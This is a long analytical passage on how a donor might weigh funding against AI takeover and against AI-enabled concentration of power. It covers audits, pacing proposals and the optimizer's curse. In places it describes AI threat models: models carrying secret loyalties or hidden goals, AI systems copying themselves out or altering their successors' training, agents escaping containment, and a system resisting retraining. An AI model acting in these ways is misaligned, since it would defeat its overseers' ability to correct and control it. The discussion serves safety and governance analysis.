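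When a measure affects both risks, she should add up its effects:

good done = (fall in takeover risk × loss from takeover) + (fall in tyranny risk × loss from tyranny)

Either term can be negative, because some measures lower one risk and raise the other.

### Measures that help against both

Auditors who look for hidden loyalties try to uncover goals that a model's makers haven't declared. They can test the model in situations where it could advance a hidden goal, search its training data and study its internal workings. The same methods could expose a goal that arose by accident, one that an earlier AI system planted in its successor, or one that an executive ordered. Hadshar gives audits as an example of work that involves no trade-off, since they make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives.

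A company usually wants to know if its model has picked up a dangerous goal by accident. But an executive who had a secret loyalty built into the model wants auditors to miss it, and he may control what they see. The company's own auditors can therefore help a lot against AI takeover but very little against a plot by the company's leaders. To address both risks, the donor should fund auditors whom the company can't dismiss.

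Information security stops people from copying a model or interfering with its training. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and an intruder could insert a secret loyalty. Many of the same controls would stop an AI system from copying itself to an outside computer or changing how engineers train the next version. But Hadshar notes that companies may find it hard to share information about what their AI can do without leaking sensitive details, and outsiders can't object to something they don't know about. Good security would tightly restrict who can copy or change a model, while still letting outsiders learn what it can do and who is using it.

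Whistleblower protection works because employees often find out before anyone else that a model has failed a safety test, or that somebody has ordered a strange change to its training. If they can report this without losing their jobs, more of them will. A plotter who expects them to talk has to tell fewer people about the plan. The protection becomes less useful as AI systems replace staff, because fewer people are left to notice anything, so it is probably most useful in the next few years.

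More time to prepare would help with both dangers too. Researchers could fix more of the faults they find in today's models before stronger ones arrive, and legislatures could pass laws before the technology changed again. Slower progress also makes a head start less valuable. If AI capabilities double every four months, a company six months ahead of its rival has systems 2.8 times as capable, compared with 1.4 times if they double once a year.

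Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Whoever built AGI first might then gain a large enough lead to decide the whole world's future. They could share their power, or sabotage their rivals and claim the resources of space. How likely such a lead is depends partly on how fast the explosion happens.

### One project or many

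Governments could merge all Western development of the most advanced AI into one project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) find that this would benefit safety because Western companies would stop racing each other and thieves would have fewer targets. The effect on the race with China is unclear, since a bigger American lead could ease the pressure to hurry or prompt China to speed up.

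The drawback is that whoever ran the project would have no Western rival. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess in the Forethought paper is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain.

The case for centralising in a single project depends partly on how bad permanent rule by a few people would be. Suppose the project cut the risk of takeover from 5% to 4% but raised the risk of such rule from 2% to 4%. If takeover would destroy all of the future's value and rule by a few people would destroy 70% of it, the project would have an expected gain of 1% of that value and an expected loss of 1.4%. If rule by a few people would destroy only 40%, the expected loss would fall to 0.8% and the project would be worth having.

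Dispersing power has its own dangers. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided forum post against centralisation, concedes that it may be harder to agree on high safety standards when there are many developers. Hadshar's proposals include building data centres in democracies outside the United States and sharing the best AI widely when this is safe. More sites would give thieves more places to attack, and any new developers would be competitors with a reason to cut corners. Hadshar replies that wider access would also let more people use AI for defence, and needn't make misuse more likely if the safeguards are good enough. That condition matters a lot because companies had trouble containing their own agents in the summer of 2026.

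### Watching for dangerous AI

Clare describes international institutions that would monitor where advanced AI is being developed and why, and perhaps shut systems down remotely. These institutions could stop a reckless company from running a dangerous model, or a dictator from using AI against other countries. But whoever controlled the institutions could also watch and disable everyone else's AI. In one of Clare's scenarios, governments peacefully hand over power to an international body to manage a global danger, and totalitarians later take control of it.

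According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan worries that alarm about climate change, pandemics or AI could lead governments to adopt policies that a totalitarian could easily exploit, such as widespread surveillance.

He thinks a single world state would have a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, so an institution that made such a state one percentage point more likely would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of tyranny. If tyranny and AI takeover are equally bad, and takeover has a 5% chance, the institution would have to remove at least about a twentieth of the takeover risk to offset this, which a competent inspectorate might manage.

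Inspecting AI projects is also much less intrusive than watching citizens. Companies train the most advanced models in large data centres, so inspectors could count the chips there without reading anyone's messages. This would change if people learned to build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, because inspectors would have a reason to look inside homes and offices.

As 80,000 Hours reads it, Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which is often cited in this debate, considers a hypothetical world in which any new technology has some chance of destroying everything, and suggests that such a world might need "preventive policing and global governance" to avoid catastrophe. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who present the paper as a call for a global surveillance state are mistaken. Somebody can accept Bostrom's suggestion and still doubt that our world is so fragile, or think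 that the police would be more dangerous than the technology. Bostrom's warning about weak institutions and Caplan's about strong ones could both be right.

80,000 Hours says it isn't sure how to weigh the two. Clare suggests research into which risks need a global institution, since individual countries may be able to handle some of them. Where a global body is necessary, its design could make it harder to capture. For example, it could have its own inspectors but need the consent of several governments before shutting anything down, though this would slow its response in an emergency.

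### Whom an obedient system obeys

Successful alignment research would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also help anyone planning a coup, who would no longer have to fear that their AI might turn on them.

Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and so refuse to help anyone seize power. Testers could search for gaps in the model specs, the documents that set out how a system should behave, before a plotter finds them. But a system that refuses orders is less under its owner's control. If it also resisted retraining, people couldn't correct a mistake in its understanding of the law.

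A system could instead refuse illegal orders but still let people switch it off or change it. The owner could then train the refusal away, unless doing so required other people's approval and outsiders could check that he hadn't done it secretly. The donor should therefore ask of any research that makes AI more obedient whom the system will obey and who can change that.

### How preventing tyranny could backfire

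Efforts to prevent concentrated power could also make it more likely. Hadshar warns that a detailed account of how a small group could take over might give somebody the idea. People who think their rivals are planning a power grab might try to act first, and might take more risks with unsafe AI to avoid losing. Stricter government oversight could stop a chief executive from seizing power but make it easier for an official to do so.

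She advises using less confrontational language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and favoring work that a plotter would struggle to misuse. Audits and transparency rules are harder to misuse than a detailed study of how to carry out a coup. Auditors still need some research on possible coups to know what to look for, but researchers don't have to publish all of it.

### The dispute over pacing

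In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories wanted the option to be available if AI began to speed up its own development. They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

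Some signatories had doubts, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he believes an extra year or two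 of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that authoritarian powers will control advanced AI if democracies don't build it, so he wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead.

To people worried about corporate power, a coordinated AI slowdown looks like a plan to keep the leading companies ahead. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. David Bellamy, who works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best. He expects that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Both men's employers compete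 with the leaders, so they have their own reasons to object. Market dominance also falls far short of unchecked control over society, although it could be a first step.

Whether they are right depends on the rules. If every company had to stop where it was, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If the limit applied only to the most advanced models, the institute could keep improving until it caught up.

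*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rule for pacing AI development. Input limits restrict the resources that go into improving AI, especially computing power. They are easy to measure, but Leicht thinks they are also fairly easy for companies to game. Safety gates require a company to meet certain standards before it continues. Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given period. Leicht wants to combine all three.

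Different AI safety rules would probably affect the balance of power differently. Capping each company's computing power at a percentage of what it already has would preserve the leaders' advantage, while setting the same maximum for every company would reduce it. Large companies can pay for safety tests more easily than small ones, and whoever writes the tests gains power over all of them. A speed limit on the most advanced models would hold back the leaders first.

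AI safety and preventing lock-in also both depend on someone enforcing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the engineers beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and he compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed. This is a serious problem for both aims, because evaluators who hoped to be hired could overlook a dangerous model as easily as a secret loyalty.

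Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent companies from making such an agreement by themselves. NPR reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow development. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Such support could settle the legal problem and give evaluators real authority, but it would also let officials decide how fast each company may advance.

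Leicht thinks the greater danger is having no careful way to slow down. Politicians frightened by AI progress might shut laboratories or come close to nationalising the industry, and pacing could avoid that. On this argument, a modest limit now would keep power more widely spread than an emergency response later.

Governments don't agree about pacing either. President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the talk of AI endangering humanity, while China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an earlier proposal for a "verified slowdown" between them, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Its proponents expect this to reduce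 both the risk of losing control and the concentration of power in companies and countries. That depends on verification, because a country that secretly kept going could gain the lead that others feared.

### Ranking measures instead of causes

Nobody has measured how much these measures would change either risk, so the table gives only the likely direction.

| Measure | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of lasting rule by a few people | What the effect depends on |
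|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits for hidden goals | Lower | Lower | Whether the company can restrict or dismiss the auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Lower | Lower | How much of the work people still do |
| One Western AI project | Probably lower | Higher | How China responds, and who supervises the project |
| Global monitoring with remote shutdown | Lower | Could go either way | Who can order a shutdown |
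| Pacing the most advanced AI | Lower if researchers use the time well | Could go either way | Who sets the limits, and whether they bind the leaders first |

Choosing a cause first can lead the donor to the wrong measure. Suppose again that takeover would destroy all of the future's value and tyranny 70% of it, and that her $10 million could pay for one of three programmes:

| Programme | Fall in takeover risk | Fall in tyranny risk | Share of the future's value gained |
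|---|---|---|---|
| More obedient AI | 4 in 10 million | −2 in 10 million | 2.6 in 10 million |
| Better containment of AI agents | 3 in 10 million | 0 | 3 in 10 million |
| Independent audits | 2 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 3.4 in 10 million |

If she decided that takeover was the bigger danger and funded whatever reduced takeover risk the most, she would choose the programme that does the least good overall. The figures are invented, but this could happen whenever the measure that works best against one danger makes the other worse.

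She still needs to compare the two dangers, though less precisely. With these figures, audits do more good than containment as long as tyranny is more than half as bad as takeover, so she can choose audits without settling whether tyranny would destroy 60% of the future's value or all of it. If tyranny were only a quarter as bad as takeover, containment would do more good than audits, and making AI more obedient would do the most.

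Evaluating individual measures also changes the estimate of neglectedness. A donor considering whether to fund audits needs to know how many of the roughly 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control are looking for secret loyalties, and how many more could do so if she paid them.

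## How uneven evidence affects the ranking

About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with a few dozen on AI-enabled power concentration. Whether the donor should therefore lean towards the smaller field depends on what "less studied" means.

Thinner evidence can mean that a risk's probability is more uncertain. Clare multiplied three rough judgments to get his 0.3% estimate for stable totalitarianism, whereas thousands of researchers and several panels of forecasters have estimated the risk from AI. It can also mean that nobody has tested the proposed remedies. Hadshar writes of power concentration, "We don't know yet what works, because so few people have tried anything." Or it can simply mean that few people are doing the work.

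A donor's money can do more good in a field with few people, because the best opportunities may still be open. But such a field usually also has few estimates of the probabilities and few tests of the remedies, which makes her estimate of how much good the money will do less trustworthy.

Uncertainty doesn't make a danger smaller, though. If the chance of a lasting tyranny is equally likely to be 0.03% or 3%, the overall chance is about 1.5%, five times Clare's figure.

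### The two risks side by side

Greaves and MacAskill multiplied the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1%, their estimate of the share of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent. The donor can do the same calculation for tyranny. For AI, the table uses their cautious 0.1% and the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers. For tyranny, it uses Clare's original and revised estimates and Caplan's 5% over a thousand years, which is about 0.5% a century if the risk is constant.

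| Risk | Chance of the outcome | Fall in risk from $1 billion | Fall in risk from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, cautious figure | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| AI, survey median | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Tyranny, Clare's first figure | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 300 million |
| Tyranny, Clare's revised figure | 0.3% | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Tyranny, Caplan's figure | 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |

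Dividing the AI figures by the tyranny figures gives six ratios, each a possible answer to the donor's question. If the two outcomes are equally bad, AI safety does more good when the ratio is above 1.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Tyranny at 1 in 30,000 | Tyranny at 0.3% | Tyranny at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 16 | 10 |

The ratio of AI to tyranny runs from 1:5 to 1,500:1, but neither extreme is a fair comparison. The 1,500:1 ratio depends on a figure that 80,000 Hours has replaced, and the 1:5 ratio compares a deliberately low estimate for AI with Caplan's best guess for tyranny. Comparing best guesses gives a ratio of 10:1 or 16:1 in favour of AI safety, which 80,000 Hours would still consider a close call. Even these ratios overstate the case for AI safety, because the survey question covered more than takeover.

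Averaging the figures doesn't help much. Greaves and MacAskill used the geometric mean to combine widely spread estimates of pandemic risk, because the highest estimate determines the order of magnitude of an ordinary average. If the donor averages both AI figures and all three tyranny figures, AI comes out about 9 times as likely as tyranny with either method. If she leaves out Clare's first figure, AI is 6 times as likely using ordinary averages but less than twice as likely using geometric means.

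The assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of cases is a guess for both risks, and it matters as much as the probabilities. If tyranny has a 0.3% chance and takeover a 5% chance, this assumption puts AI safety ahead by a factor of 16. That lead would fall to 1.6 if $1 billion prevented 10% of tyrannies because the easy work was still undone. It would rise to 160 if the money prevented only 0.1% because nobody knows what to do.

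A billion dollars is also too large a unit for such a small field. It is 250 times the only public grant round Hadshar knew of in September 2025, so nobody has a plan for spending it. The donor's $10 million is 2.5 times that round. She would learn more by asking what particular organisations could do with her money than by dividing the estimated effect of a billion dollars by 100.

Some evidence suggests that estimates for this kind of work leave little room for error. MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, discusses an earlier draft of the paper, which included a simple model of influencing a future world government. In the model, influencing that government did about 30 times as much good as giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. That lead would disappear if one input were ten times too high and another three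 times too high.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

If the donor picks the option with the highest estimated value, she should expect it to do less good than she estimated, even if her estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because she overestimated it, and picking the highest estimate selects for both. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

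*Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the average disappointment would be about 1.5. The donor has considered about ten, from asteroid detection to space settlement.

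The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their paper's simulation. If one option is far better than the rest, it will usually have the highest estimate even when chance hasn't inflated that estimate. The optimizer's curse therefore matters more for choosing between AI safety and preventing tyranny than between AI safety and asteroid detection.

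Overestimation of the top-ranked option also matters more when some estimates are less accurate than others. If two options are both truly worth zero, and the errors in their estimates have standard deviations of 1 and 2, each option ranks higher half the time. When the first ranks higher, its estimate is too high by 0.36 on average, compared with 1.43, four times as much, when the second does.

If the donor chooses AI safety because it has the highest estimate, she should expect somewhat less value than she calculated. If a large allowance for neglectedness puts power concentration first instead, she should be prepared for a larger shortfall, because more of its lead may come from error.

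She can't avoid the optimizer's curse by refusing to write down numbers. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) describes someone who feels decent about funding one group and compares this with how they feel about other opportunities. This informal thinking still involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

### Shrinking weak estimates

The usual correction is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and to move it further when the evidence is weak. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which is a method of this kind.

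In an invented example, a donor measures the good done per dollar on a log10 scale, where 0 means 1 unit, 1 means 10 units and 2 means 100. Before looking at any particular cause, she expects a score of about 0, with a variance of 1, so she thinks there is roughly a two-thirds chance that a cause does between a tenth of a unit and 10 units of good per dollar.

She then estimates the value of two causes. Her estimate for the well-studied one is 2, with an error variance of 1, so it is usually right to within a factor of 10. Her estimate for the thinly studied one is 2.5, with an error variance of 4, so it is usually right only to within a factor of 100.

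When the prior mean is 0, the corrected score is

estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The well-studied cause shrinks to 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the thinly studied one to 2.5 × 1/5 = 0.5, which reverses their order. The thinly studied cause's estimate started about three times as high as the other's, and its middle estimate is now about a third as high.

But this overstates the change, because a score of 0.5 is the middle of a range and the donor cares about the average. Since the scale is logarithmic, good outcomes in a wide range raise the average more than bad ones lower it. If *v* is the variance that remains after the correction, the expected value is about 1.15 × *v* above the corrected score.

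| | Well-studied cause | Thinly studied cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2 (100 units) | 2.5 (316 units) |
| Corrected score | 1 (10 units) | 0.5 (3 units) |
| Remaining variance | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected value | 1.58 (38 units) | 1.42 (26 units) |
| Expected value if the prior variance is 2 | 2.10 (126 units) | 2.37 (234 units) |

In expected value, the well-studied cause leads by a factor of only 1.4. The last row repeats the calculation for a donor who starts out thinking that causes differ more widely. The well-studied cause still has the higher corrected score, but the thinly studied one now has almost twice its expected value. The ranking therefore depends on how much causes differ in general, and she knows even less about that than about tyranny.

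The mathematics also exaggerates the upside because it sets no upper limit on the true value, although a probability can't exceed 100% and no programme can prevent more than all of a risk. These limits cut more from the wider range.

The charity evaluator GiveWell has long argued for distrusting weak estimates. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky addressed donors who rely entirely on explicit formulas in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A reader's summary, *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, describes Karnofsky's conclusion as a preference for better-grounded estimates over weaker ones, and adds that the proper correction is usually too difficult to formalise.

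Arguably, once the donor has corrected her estimate, she should act on it like any other. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* rejects this view for treating a well-understood reason for acting as equivalent to a poorly understood one. MichaelA leans towards maximising expected value, provided that the figures already include sceptical priors and an allowance for the optimiser's curse. This seems the better rule for the donor, because she shouldn't penalise weak evidence again if her correction already accounts for it. But the rule is only as good as the correction, and here she would be inventing most of the inputs.

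### Squishy probabilities

Greaves and Tarsney call a probability "squishy" when it is so subjective that reasonable people can disagree widely about it, as with the chance of permanently improving values or institutions.

MacAskill replies that anyone who decides not to fund this work must think its chance of success is low, and that this low estimate is just as speculative. A donor who says that $1 billion would prevent 0.001% of tyrannies is guessing as much as one who says 1%.

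Greaves and Tarsney suggest why she might still prefer the lower figure. Perhaps she should start out fairly confident that any given choice has only an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and move only a little from that starting point if her evidence about a particular choice is weak. They cite a formal version of this idea in Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022). In Russell's dialogue, Pascal gives a stranger his wallet in return for a tiny chance of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. His friend advises him to consider that he may have miscalculated how much his options are worth.

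This argument applies to the 1% in the template for both dangers. Suppose the donor starts by expecting $1 billion to remove 0.001% of a risk, and her estimates for AI safety and preventing tyranny are both 1%. As before, she uses a variance of 1 for her prior, 1 for the error in the AI estimate and 4 for the error in the tyranny estimate. The expected share removed falls to about 0.12% for AI and 0.03% for tyranny. The tyranny figure falls further because its evidence is weaker, so AI safety's lead grows from 16 times to almost 60 times.

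Whether she should start with so much confidence depends on which choices she compares hers with. Most decisions don't affect humanity's long-term course, but most also aren't attempts to influence a powerful technology while people are still building it. If she compares her choice only with other such attempts, she has very few cases to learn from, and a confident prior is harder to justify.

### When there may be no ranking

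Almost any action affects the far future in ways nobody can foresee. Going shopping today instead of tomorrow could change who meets whom, and eventually who exists. Greaves and MacAskill think people can ignore such effects when comparing everyday options, because the unforeseeable good is as likely as the unforeseeable harm. They think AI safety is different. Work meant to make AI safer can fail or backfire, but saying that such work is no more likely to help than to harm would be too pessimistic.

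Work to prevent tyranny is harder to judge because there are specific reasons to expect both good and harm from it. A report on possible coups might help legislators prevent one, but it might also help someone plan one. A donor can't assume these effects cancel out and has no reliable way to weigh them.

Greaves and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen have developed this challenge. If the evidence doesn't support any particular number, perhaps the donor shouldn't settle on one. On one account, she should hold a set of probability estimates that each fit what she knows. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set. If her set contains all the figures in the side-by-side table, AI safety does more good on some estimates and less on others, so neither option is better.

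The two grants can be unranked without being equally good. If they were equally good, adding $10,000 to one would make it the better choice. Unranked grants can remain unranked after such a small improvement. She may choose either, and her evidence wouldn't show that someone who chose the other was wrong.

Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether people should hold such sets, but they doubt that this would undermine the case for longtermism. For AI safety to do less good than bednets, the donor would have to combine three very low figures:

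- an expected 100 trillion future people
- a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 0.001% share of that risk removed by $1 billion

Together, these estimates give 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. The paper rejects this combination as unreasonable and, less confidently, excludes it from a reasonable set of estimates. This confidence comes from a huge margin, since AI safety was still 4,000 times as effective as bednets on the smallest of the paper's three population estimates. AI safety leads preventing tyranny by a factor of only 10 or 16, so imprecision is a much bigger problem for this ranking than for longtermism in general.

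Still, overlapping ranges don't always prevent a ranking. Suppose the donor thinks the chance that somebody builds very powerful AI this century is anywhere from 10% to 80%, and that if they do, takeover has a 5% chance and lasting tyranny a 1% chance. The risk of takeover is then between 0.5% and 4%, and the risk of tyranny between 0.1% and 0.8%. The ranges overlap, but takeover is five times as likely as tyranny whichever estimate she uses, because both risks are proportional to the chance that somebody builds such AI.

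Uncertainty about how hard it is to make AI obedient doesn't cancel out in this way, because obedient AI lowers one risk and can raise the other. The donor could therefore still have a ranking if she were very unsure when powerful AI will arrive, but not if she were equally unsure how well it will follow instructions.

People often dislike unknown odds. Many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one whose mix they don't know. A donor with this preference might choose AI safety because its odds seem better known. Greaves and MacAskill think the preference is irrational, and that an altruist who has it should apply it to how the world turns out, not to how much difference she makes.

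Applied that way, it could favour the less-studied danger. If the risk of tyranny could be 0.03% or 3%, a programme that removes 1% of that risk achieves a hundred times as much at the higher figure. Like insurance, the programme helps most when things are worst, and it slightly narrows the range of possible futures.

### How robust the AI estimates are

The calculations so far use a smaller error for the AI estimates because more people have studied the danger. That error may be too small, since AI researchers still disagree widely and months of debate did little to bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement.

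Estimates of the total risk of human extinction have had the same problem. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2008 survey of conference participants and a 2020 literature review, and the estimates in both ranged from about 1% to 50%. The range hadn't visibly narrowed in twelve years, but this is weak evidence about how opinion changed, because a review includes older estimates.

Study usually improves a forecast when people can compare their predictions with what happened, as weather forecasters can every day. Nobody can make that comparison for the end of human control, so further study mostly gives people a more detailed account of how a takeover could happen. They can agree about every detail and still disagree about how likely a takeover is.

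The number of respondents is also a poor guide to a survey's accuracy, because respondents have read many of the same arguments. Suppose one person's estimate has an error variance of 4, with 1 from that person's own mistakes and 3 from mistakes everybody shares. Averaging a thousand estimates removes nearly all of the individual error but none of the shared error, so the variance falls only to about 3. In the earlier example, the estimate for the well-studied cause would then shrink from 2 to about 0.5, the same as for the thinly studied cause.

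Researchers also choose their own field. If 100 students learn about AI risk and form estimates spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and only those above 10% go on to work on it, the average estimate in the field is 15%, although the whole group's average is 10%. This can happen even if the students are honest and careful. The same bias affects people who study tyranny, and it may be stronger in a field with a few dozen members and hardly any jobs, since only the most worried will join.

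AI safety has better evidence about what its remedies can do. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model, ask auditors to find it and count how often they succeed. They can also test whether an agent can escape containment. The results gradually replace guesses about the 1%, although they don't show how likely a takeover is. Some of these experiments also help with preventing tyranny, because a planted goal can stand in for a secret loyalty.

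### When to pay for research

The donor could spend part of her money on finding out more about the cause with thinner evidence before she commits the rest.

Suppose $10 million spent on AI safety does 10 units of good. The same amount spent on preventing power concentration has a 30% chance of doing 25 units and a 70% chance of doing 2. The average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 2 = 8.9, so without further evidence a funder should choose AI safety. But she could first pay $500,000 for a study and then spend the remaining $9.5 million on whichever cause looks better.

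| Plan | Expected good |
|---|---|
| Everything to AI safety | 10 |
| Everything to preventing power concentration | 8.9 |
| A study that is always right, then the better cause | 13.8 |
| A study that is right 80% of the time | 11.9 |
| A study that is right 60% of the time | 9.9 |

A perfect study would be worth up to $3.1 million of her $10 million. One that is right 80% of the time is clearly worth buying at $500,000, even if the delay reduced the good either cause could do by a tenth. One that is right 60% of the time isn't quite worth it. If the best case for power concentration were 9 units instead of 25, no study would be worth anything to her, because she would choose AI safety whatever the result.

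A public study can also guide other donors. If donors with another $90 million followed its result, and larger grants did as much good per dollar, even the study that is right 60% of the time would pay for itself. Greaves and Tarsney think the value of information is a reason to test many promising strategies, even if one of them, such as reducing existential risk, initially seems much better than the rest.

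In the comments on MichaelA's post, MichaelStJules raised two objections. The first was that it may be too difficult ever to identify a long-term project as reliably good, because there is so little feedback. The second was that published research can also help people whose aims the donor doesn't share. MichaelA replied that there was hardly any evidence for the first claim. He guessed that only 50 to 1,000 people had done serious work to identify the best long-term projects, and that fewer had assessed their cost-effectiveness, so it was too early to give up. The objection about helping people with other aims is more worrying for research on coups than for most other research.

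She should fund research that could change her choice. Trials of remedies seem more promising than another survey about the probability of tyranny, which might produce the same wide disagreement as the surveys about AI. She could pay outside auditors to look for secret loyalties that a cooperating company has planted in its AI systems, or pay lawyers to find out whether a contract between an AI company and a government stops either from gaining too much control. She could also fund tests of how AI systems respond to illegal orders from somebody in authority.

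### Bearing the risk in mind

Research is especially valuable when some projects could do harm. Suppose a set of projects to prevent power concentration has a 60% chance of removing 2% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%. The expected reduction is 0.6 × 2% − 0.4 × 1% = 0.8%. If research could show in advance when the projects would backfire, people could drop them in those cases, and the expected reduction would rise to 1.2%. Adding people to the field before anyone has done that research would increase harmful efforts along with useful ones.

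This helps explain why Hadshar advises most people to keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly, even though she ranks it highly. 80,000 Hours labels the profile "exploratory", and the experts Hadshar consulted disagree about whether power grabs, economic forces or control of information matters most.

She thinks some people could do good work now, for instance by building AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. But she thinks anyone who lacks good judgment about what might backfire, and has nobody with good judgment to ask, should probably work on something else. Forethought has a form for people who want to join the field, and can sometimes help them find funding or a mentor.

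Keeping the risk in mind takes little effort, and it matters most for people who already work at AI companies or on AI governance and safety, because their decisions often affect who controls AI. If the graduate takes a job in AI safety and her employer asks her to restrict access to a dangerous model, she can ask who will keep access and who will check how they use it.
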